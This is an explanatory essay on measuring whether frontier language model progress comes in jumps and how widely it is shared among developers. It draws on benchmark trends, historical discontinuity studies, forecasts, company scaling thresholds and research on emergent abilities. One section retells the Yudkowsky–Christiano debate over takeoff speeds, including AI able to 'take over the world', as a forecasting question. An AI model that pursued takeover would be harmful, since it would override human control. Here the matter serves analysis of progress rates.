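# How to measure whether frontier language model progress comes in jumps and how widely it is spread across developers

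## What a jump is, what spread is, and why they are separate questions

Frontier language models are the most capable AI systems that read and write text, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. They have improved very fast since about 2020. People who follow them disagree about whether the improvement comes in sudden leaps with quiet stretches between them or is fairly steady. They also disagree about whether the gains come from one company at a time or from many at nearly the same time. People tend to treat these two questions as one, partly because the writers who first raised them did.

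Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems, with the percentage solved as the score. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. In practice this usually means the public frontier, which counts only released models, because outsiders can rarely test the others. The public frontier can therefore be lower than the actual frontier. For example, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work can keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). If the company keeps training models during the pause, its best internal score will rise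 while its best public score stays the same.

### Why the chart is a staircase

A chart of the frontier over time looks like a staircase even if the underlying progress is steady, because developers release models only at intervals. Suppose a developer (an organisation that trains its own large models) improves its best internal model by exactly one point a month and releases a version in months 0, 3, 4 and 10. The public sees gains of three points, one point and six points. The six-point gain looks like a breakthrough, but it is just six months of progress at the same rate. Measuring the rate of progress therefore requires dividing each gain by the time since the previous release.

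Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares the same data in several ways. One version, the record series, includes only models that beat every earlier model when released. Another carries the current record forward day by day, producing a staircase, and a third draws a straight line from each record to the next. The third is meant to address a bias in the staircase, which stays flat between releases while underlying capability keeps rising. If the underlying gain is one point a month and releases come every six months, the public record is on average three points below the true level, but with monthly releases it is only half a point below. So if developers start releasing more often, the record will rise by an extra two and a half points in this example, and progress will seem to have sped up even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

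### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

Writers on AI use "discontinuity" for at least three different events, and much of the argument is between people who mean different ones.

A level jump is a one-time rise above the trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate. If the old trend is $S = a + bt$, with $t$ in months, a level jump of size $J$ puts the frontier $J/b$ months ahead of trend, and it stays that far ahead. If the slope instead changes from $b$ to $b'$, the frontier is $(b'/b - 1)t$ months ahead after $t$ months, so a doubled slope adds one month to the lead every month.

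We therefore can't tell from a single new model whether progress jumped once or sped up. Suppose a model comes out six months after the last record and lands six months ahead of trend. A one-off jump worth six months would explain this equally as well as a doubling of the rate of progress since the last record. Six months later, the frontier would still be six months ahead of trend after a one-off jump, but twelve months ahead if the rate had doubled.

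Older technologies provide examples of each. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 historical trends and measured how many years ahead of its expected date each advance came. Nuclear weapons were a level jump of about seven thousand years in energy released per weight of explosive. Land speed records mainly show a change in rate. Around the arrival of jet-propelled vehicles, the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no single record came more than ten years early against a straight line through all the records. If one splits the records into several trends, a few came 12 to 25 years early, so the result depends on how one draws the line. A superconducting material discovered in 1987 came 140 years early and also marked the start of much faster progress.

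Whether something counts as a jump depends as much on what you measure as on which trend line you compare it with. Nuclear weapons were seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but it is not clear that they made any progress in explosive power per unit of cost.

The third meaning is crossing a practical threshold, where a small change in the thing measured makes a large change in what follows. The usual illustration is a nuclear reactor, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used in a written debate about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the number of neutrons is multiplied by some factor each time. If the factor rose from 0.999 to 1.001, a chart of it would show an increase of only 0.2%, but after ten thousand generations the reaction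 would be about 22,000 times its starting size instead of about one part in 22,000 of it.

Benchmarks are poor at detecting this sort of event. Yudkowsky's AI example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says the second version, unlike the first, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Whether a tool is good enough to replace something depends on its users and their alternatives, so a smooth line on a benchmark chart doesn't show whether it has reached that point.

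### Spread, and the four combinations

Spread is how evenly developers share the frontier scores, the records or the causes of progress. Its measures include who holds the record, how far behind the others are, and the lag between one developer first reaching a score and another reaching it. These measures can disagree. For example, two developers may trade the record every month while relying on a method that only one of them invented.

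Gains can also be spread across many domains (kinds of task) or concentrated in a few. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures: a mathematics index, the length of software task that models can complete, and its own index combining many benchmarks. On the fourth, a test of machine-learning programming in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Developers have trained hardest on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so the acceleration may not extend to other domains. But the evidence that the fourth measure is an exception is thin, because it has only about a year of data from before progress sped up on the others.

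Since a jump concerns the shape of the frontier over time and spread concerns who is near it, all four combinations can occur.

| | Concentrated in one developer | Spread across developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Jump** | AlphaFold 2: performance far beyond what the protein-folding field expected, from DeepMind alone | Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering: OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and several rivals followed within about six months |
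| **Smooth** | The most advanced computer chips: regular improvements, with one manufacturer, TSMC, very hard to get ahead of | Chess programs from 1984 to 2018: no advance in the top rating more than ten years early, and many different makers at the top over the period |

The entry for reasoning models is mixed. Epoch AI's best-fitting description combines a one-off jump with a slope two to three times steeper, and several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The entry for chess depends on a ten-year threshold, which is sensible for bridges and cathedrals but too coarse for language models, because a model that arrived even one year early would be big news.

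One developer can also jump while the frontier stays smooth. Suppose developers A and B take turns setting the record, which rises by two points every two months and now stands at 154. Developer C has been stuck at 144 for a year, then releases a model that scores 156. C's best score has risen by twelve points, by far the largest gain in its history, and its employees and customers will see a major advance. But the frontier has risen by only two points, on schedule.

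Something similar may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model of spring 2026 that set off much of the recent argument. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been lagging on the Epoch Capabilities Index and "may have simply caught up". Todd also considers other explanations, including an unusually large training run, but a chart of Anthropic's models alone could not test the catch-up explanation.

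### Where the dispute came from

The argument is older than today's language models. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in 2008. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each invention becomes a starting point for the next.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later gave the gradual view its best-known form in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. His argument relies largely on financial incentives. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and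 collect six months of enormous profits. Hence, before anyone trains a really powerful AI, "someone else can train a slightly worse AI".

"Slightly worse" is a claim about smoothness and "someone else" is a claim about spread, and the first can be true without the second. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the first critical nuclear pile, at the University of Chicago. An almost critical pile existed an hour earlier, but it was the same pile, built by the same people, and nobody could have made money from it.

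Yudkowsky's broader objection was that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has less than 10% of the effect. He could think of no earlier company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but no space programme. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness in the modern sense, whereas engineers are, and that the quantity people are trying to improve tends to change smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this reply dismissed the example without answering it. He held that human evolution shows a small change in design can produce many abilities at once, whatever the designer was aiming at.

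Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go, as examples of concentrated progress. He thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many pieces into one working system. Christiano attributed the jump in Go to investment, because individual programmers had been setting the record before a large laboratory entered the field. Even so, he estimated the jump at a few years of progress, and he did not expect another in a field where companies had already spent enormous sums.

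Whether jumps become rarer as spending rises probably depends mainly on what causes them. If they come from neglected problems suddenly getting money, they should become rarer. If they come from ideas that work only once all the parts are in place, more spending may just make them happen sooner.

### What each view predicts about measurements

Christiano expected single projects to leap when they discover a missing trick, "but not for sota" (the state of the art, or frontier), because the leading teams have already found the easy improvements. The frontier in a heavily funded field should therefore stay close to its trend, with a competitor not far behind. He allowed that a newcomer improving faster than everyone else could produce a big leap if it waited long enough before releasing anything, but he bet that newcomers would mostly release earlier, with something slightly worse than the leader's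 model. He also expected "arbitrary decisions about when to release something" to determine the size of the steps in usefulness, which is the staircase pattern described earlier.

A steeper slope, however, is consistent with his view. He expected AI to speed up AI research, with each doubling of the pace taking less time than the one before, perhaps a year, then six months, then three. Anyone who cites a doubling in the rate of progress to refute the gradual view is confusing two of the three discontinuities.

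Yudkowsky's predictions are harder to state. He expected some capabilities to appear when nothing nearly as good was in use, and he expected one group to hold them at that point. But he doubted that anyone could measure overall progress ("What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"), and said he would have no right to be very surprised if AI coding tools stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone whose view allows so many outcomes should not claim credit afterwards when something surprising happens. That seems fair. For the same reason, a record of smooth progress supports Christiano's view but is not very strong evidence against Yudkowsky's, since his main concern was a threshold that might not show on a chart until somebody crossed it.

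In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky named a result that might decide the matter. He said that EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view at the frontier of AI, if the result was true. In the same message, he said he had trouble working out how many frames an earlier system, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, we can't tell whether EfficientZero broke a trend.

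Chess has the same difficulty. In a discussion of forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether neural networks make a noticeable jump in a graph of chess-engine quality over time. AI Impacts' chess series stops in 2018, two years before Stockfish, the leading engine, adopted a neural network, so it can't show whether that change produced a jump.

### Why companies need the distinction

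Some AI companies have written the rate of progress into their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year, with the doubling plausibly due in large part to automated research. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 9, and in a doubled year it grows by a factor of 81. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the best rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research, whichever is faster.

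This is a test for a change of slope, but a one-time jump in level could also meet it. A single jump worth twelve months, added to a normal year's progress, would produce two years of progress in one year without speeding up progress afterwards. The policy guards against this with a second criterion, which is a matter of judgement: whether a continuation of the trend would probably bring still more acceleration. The test also does not require Anthropic to be ahead of its rivals, so a company could meet such a threshold while trailing them.

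*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met the threshold in a 10 November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the filing covers the company's rate of progress.

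OpenAI has a comparable rule with a higher threshold. One of its triggers is AI that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The duration requirement excludes a one-time jump more clearly than Anthropic's wording does. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can apply the rule as written, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how to recognise an equivalent one.

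## Measuring a jump against past trends and recorded forecasts

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both compare new progress with a baseline, and calling a new model a jump requires one too. The baseline can be an extension of the earlier trend or forecasts recorded before the model came out. These two baselines can give opposite answers about whether a model is a jump.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

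AI Impacts' study of older technologies relied on past data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they pursued, they looked for something measurable that the invention should have improved, such as pounds of cotton ginned per worker per day, and for historical data on it. At each new record they estimated the rate of progress up to the previous record. They then calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

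$$\text{years ahead of trend} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past rate per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new invention reaches 800 units. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the invention came 95 years early.

Because of the subtraction, the formula gives zero if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all the progress expected for that century at once.

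For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. Two units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of a percent a year. At that compound rate, going from 600 to 800 takes about 86 years, so the invention comes 81 years early instead of 95.

AI Impacts called a lead of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall outside any plausible continuation of it. This matters because when the old data are sparse or scattered, many lines fit them about equally well, so a new point that misses one of those lines isn't very surprising.

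### What the historical cases show

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Twelve trends had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. AI Impacts also calculated that, in an average trend, large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but supplied 14% of total progress.

AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends because of how the researchers found their candidates. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. If only 10% of all trends contained a jump, but people were nine times as likely to suggest those trends as the others, half of the suggestions would contain a jump. Even the upper bound is a little uncertain, since the researchers examined some trends over short periods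 and may have missed jumps outside them.

The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show how much depends on the analyst's choices. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC. The tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen over seven thousand years, and the pyramid stood 62.5 metres high. On those rounded figures, it represents about 43,000 years of progress if the old trend was linear and about 11,500 if it was exponential. The next pyramid, at Meidum, was also far ahead of the old trend, but Grace didn't count that jump as robust because the trend after Djoser was unclear. She thinks the more basic event was a change in the growth rate that began with Djoser. The faster growth lasted about a century and five pyramids, and then nothing taller was built for nearly four thousand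 years.

The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it, is a less secure case. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. If warship size was growing exponentially, the Great Eastern came about 400 years early. But a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, fits the warship data better. In this case that date is the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, and a ship of any size could not have been much earlier, because the curve reaches infinity about that many years after the Great Eastern. The warships' own jumps (eleven in tonnage and six in displacement) all disappear under the hyperbola.

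A steep enough curve can make almost any jump look like part of the trend, which is a reason to distrust a curve that someone chose after seeing the data. The hyperbola did fit the warships well, but it was a poor guide to what came next. The Great Eastern lost money, and nobody seems to have built a larger ship for forty years.

The result can also depend on the measure, as it did for nuclear weapons. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the past trend in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so a measure of how fast long documents were delivered would have shown no progress.

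Some measures also include only systems that meet a minimum requirement, so they miss earlier progress. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner and more than three hundred years ahead of the past trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had been able to fly far enough to appear in the data. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump.

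### From years to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record ECI scores set by reasoning models and found that they rose by 14 points a year. At that rate, a model would have to gain 140 points at once to pass AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress in a single jump. That is more than the 120-point gap between StableLM, a weak 2023 model that scores 54, and the November 2026 record of 174.

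The formula works just as well with time measured in months, and records are frequent enough to use it that way. Reasoning models set thirteen successive records between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every seven or eight weeks.

The 174 belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, about 2.2 months before. Fourteen points a year is 1.17 points a month, so:

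$$\text{months ahead of trend} = \frac{174 - 169}{1.17} - 2.2 \approx 2.1$$

How early a release looks depends on the past rate used for comparison. Epoch AI found a slope of 6 points a year for models that don't reason, and by that rate Fable 5.2 was nearly eight months early. By the rate between December 2025 and September 2026, about 19 points a year, it was less than one month early.

The result also depends on whether one measures from the last record or from the whole trend. A straight line through the thirteen records, extended to 9 November, gives about 168, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead. The formula gives only two months because GPT-6 Astra was already three months ahead of the line, and the formula counts only what Fable 5.2 added. A change of slope can therefore appear as a run of small leads that carries the frontier well above its old trend without any one model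 counting as a jump.

A lead of two months is also within the measurement error. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to five and a half months of progress. Scores also change after publication, partly because Epoch AI estimates them all together, so new results shift old ones. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and its score had risen by three points by November. If it had stayed at 166, Fable 5.2 would have been 4.7 months ahead of trend instead of 2.1. Fable 5.2's step up from the previous record probably fails AI Impacts' standard of robustness, but its distance from the whole trend is more likely to meet it.

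Measuring jumps also requires deciding when to replace an old rate. AI Impacts generally kept the old rate after one surprising record and started a new trend only after two in a row. OpenAI's first reasoning models would have met this condition. Against the slope of 6 points a year, o1-mini was about ten months early in September 2024 and o1 about nine months early that December. The next record, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, was half a month early by the old rate and nearly two months late by the new rate of 14 points a year. But nobody knew the new rate in March 2025, so anyone who does this calculation today is choosing the rate after seeing the outcome.

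### Forecasts written down in advance

Recorded forecasts remove that freedom because the forecaster must commit to a number and a date. In a survey by AI Digest, an AI newsletter publisher, 421 respondents predicted several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
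|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = a strong reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did well overall, but FrontierMath shows how a year-end forecast can hide a jump. The best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Most of the forecasters answered after that announcement, so their starting point already included the jump. The result a year later was almost exactly what they expected.

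Cybench was the big surprise, at 20 points above the forecast. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and suggested two reasons for the low forecast. Some people had argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking. Either reason could make the forecast too low without a jump in what the models could do.

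The forecasters were also an unusual group, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. If they are not surprised by fast progress, that doesn't show the progress was ordinary.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the survey again for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a closing date of 25 January and defined the combined forecast as the median of the forecasters' individual medians. One question was what the year's highest ECI score would be. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, opened a market on the same question.

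In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave the highest probability, 29%, to a score from 170 up to 175. In April that bracket was still the most likely at 28%, but 175 to 180 had risen from 19% to 26%. Assuming probability is spread evenly within each bracket, the market's median was about 172 in March and 174 in April. No released model had yet scored above 162.

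Fable 5.2's 174 was five months ahead of the fitted line, but it matched the market's April median and fell in the bracket that traders had rated most likely. They had evidently expected progress to speed up, or at least thought it likely enough to move their bets. It is harder to tell whether they had good reasons, because the market was small, with 28,000 units of Manifold's play money traded by April, and its probabilities were spread over a range of more than 20 points.

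The market was still open at the start of December. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, and the final figure could be higher than 174. Manifold uses Epoch AI's latest official scores, but if the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the bets may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, though this moved the stronger models' scores by only about a point on average.

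### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who specialises in AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey, although she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. In January 2026, her median prediction for the year's highest ECI score was 169. This was almost a pure extrapolation, since the record was then 154 and had recently been growing at 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released nearly four months before the end of the year, was the first model to reach 169. Fable 5.2 then scored five points higher, which matched the market's April forecast but was well above Cotra's January one. A claim that a model surprised forecasters should therefore include the date of the forecast.

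Cotra's other main forecast failed much sooner. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The longest in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend looked faster, and she put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at about 40.

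Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, as she explained on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). She now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured.

If time horizons double every six months, going from 4.8 hours to 12 should take 7.9 months. Opus 4.6 did it in 2.5, which put it 5.4 months ahead of trend. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from more than a month and a half behind trend to 20 months ahead. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She gave more weight to the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. The result is a reasonable basis for revising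 a forecast for the end of the year, but not for measuring the size of the jump.

Her time-horizon forecast failed within weeks while her index forecast held until the autumn, probably partly because the index forecast was much bolder. When Epoch AI launched its index, it noted that a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Opus 4.5 scored 150, so by this conversion 24 hours corresponds to about 162 points, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April. A score of 169 corresponds to about 67 hours.

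Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific tasks, five of which she thought 80% likely to come true by the end of the year and five 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how they stood in August. AI had done much better than she expected in mathematics, where several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and others had settled more than a dozen open questions. Progress in video and event planning was roughly as she expected, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and she warned that such tasks are also easier for AI.

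### Whose expectations

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and members of the public to forecast time horizons at an 80% success rate. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were close, at 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, towards the end of the survey period, so some respondents may have known about it and others not.

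The groups disagreed much more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 for the superforecasters, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. A model that did it in 2028 would match the superforecasters' median but be two years ahead of the experts' and nine years ahead of the public's.

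## Scaling experiments: when the choice of score makes a jump

Jumps are hard to study from public releases because a new model usually differs from the last in size, training data and method. In a scaling experiment, researchers train a family of models the same way, changing only the scale, and give every model the same test.

Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training text, or the amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations called FLOPs. During training, a model mostly learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how poor those predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, along curves known as scaling laws. Scores on particular tasks often don't improve as smoothly, and researchers disagree about why.

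### The 2022 claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper gathers published results for several model families. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOPs, and Google's LaMDA models until it reached about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

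Another of their cases is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be why. But a large enough version of Google's PaLM later scored above chance without the suggested change in architecture.

Wei and colleagues also noted that such evidence could be misleading, because many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right and so could hide gradual improvement. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the probability assigned to the correct answer rose with model size, even among the small models whose scores were flat. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because some jumps appeared on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps to get wrong.

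### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, any wrong step makes the answer wrong, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The answer is then right with probability $p^{30}$.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
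| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% takes the model from failing nearly always to succeeding about three times in four. The test also needs enough questions to detect early progress. A model with 80% accuracy per step would most likely score zero on a 100-question test, as would a much worse model.

The choice of score can even determine whether a model is ahead of trend. Suppose a developer releases three models six months apart, which get 90%, 95% and 99% of steps right. The third model is about twelve months ahead of the trend set by the first two if we score whole answers. It is about a month behind if we score the percentage of steps right, because the first gain was five points and the second only four. If we assume instead that the error rate falls by a constant proportion each month, the third model is eight months ahead, because the error rate first fell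 to a half and then to a fifth of its previous level. Partial credit can remove an artificial jump, but evaluators still have to choose the scale on which they expect progress to be steady.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this arithmetic into a general explanation of emergence. If loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, the chance of getting an answer of $L$ tokens entirely right is roughly

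$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Nothing sudden happens to $p$, but the accuracy curve gets steeper as answers get longer.

They tested this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the models seemed to acquire these abilities suddenly. The jump disappeared when the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above zero on exact answers.

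For other companies' models, the researchers had to rely mainly on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full marks or none. This would be weaker evidence if the same two rules also scored most of the tasks without jumps. Better evidence came from rescoring LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when the researchers scored the probabilities it gave to each option. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

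Schaeffer and colleagues said that some emergent abilities might still be real. But their results mean that a sudden rise on a pass-or-fail test is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model.

### Scores that stay flat anyway

Some jumps remain after a change of score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam benchmarks, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct choice, a continuous score, and it began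 to rise only at about the same loss.

After the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually. In the terms used for frontier trends, this looks more like a change of slope than a level jump. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data.

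*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense under a continuous score. Its more basic objection to the 2023 argument is that the pass-or-fail score may be the one people care about. A program with one fatal error in 30 lines doesn't run, and an attacker who completes most of the steps of a break-in may still get nothing. In such cases the steep curve accurately shows how useful or dangerous the model is. Yudkowsky had this sort of practical threshold in mind with his reactor.

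### Transitions inside a training run

A jump can also come from chance. Training runs with the same recipe can start from different random numbers, called seeds, and researchers usually train only one large model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

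For example, if three in ten training runs succeed at one model size and seven in ten at the next, a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success. It would then probably report that the ability emerged at the larger size.

The same team then took a language model with half a billion parameters, scrambled its final layers in 80 ways, and retrained each version on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some versions scored near zero because they never relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer. The rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times as large relearned the format every time. The split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule didn't create it, but answering in a multiple-choice format is a modest skill.

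Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such transitions. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next, just as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy showed most of the improvement. Larger models made the transition earlier and more reliably.

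Models do undergo real transitions, but some are over long before release. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. That is within the first 0.2% of a three-trillion-token run.

Later stages of training may matter more for frontier models. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters improved abruptly after long plateaus during this kind of training. The score counted only full passes, so the lack of partial credit may again explain some of the abruptness.

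### Predicting the threshold

Wei and colleagues treated emergent abilities as unpredictable by definition. Since then, several groups have tried to predict them.

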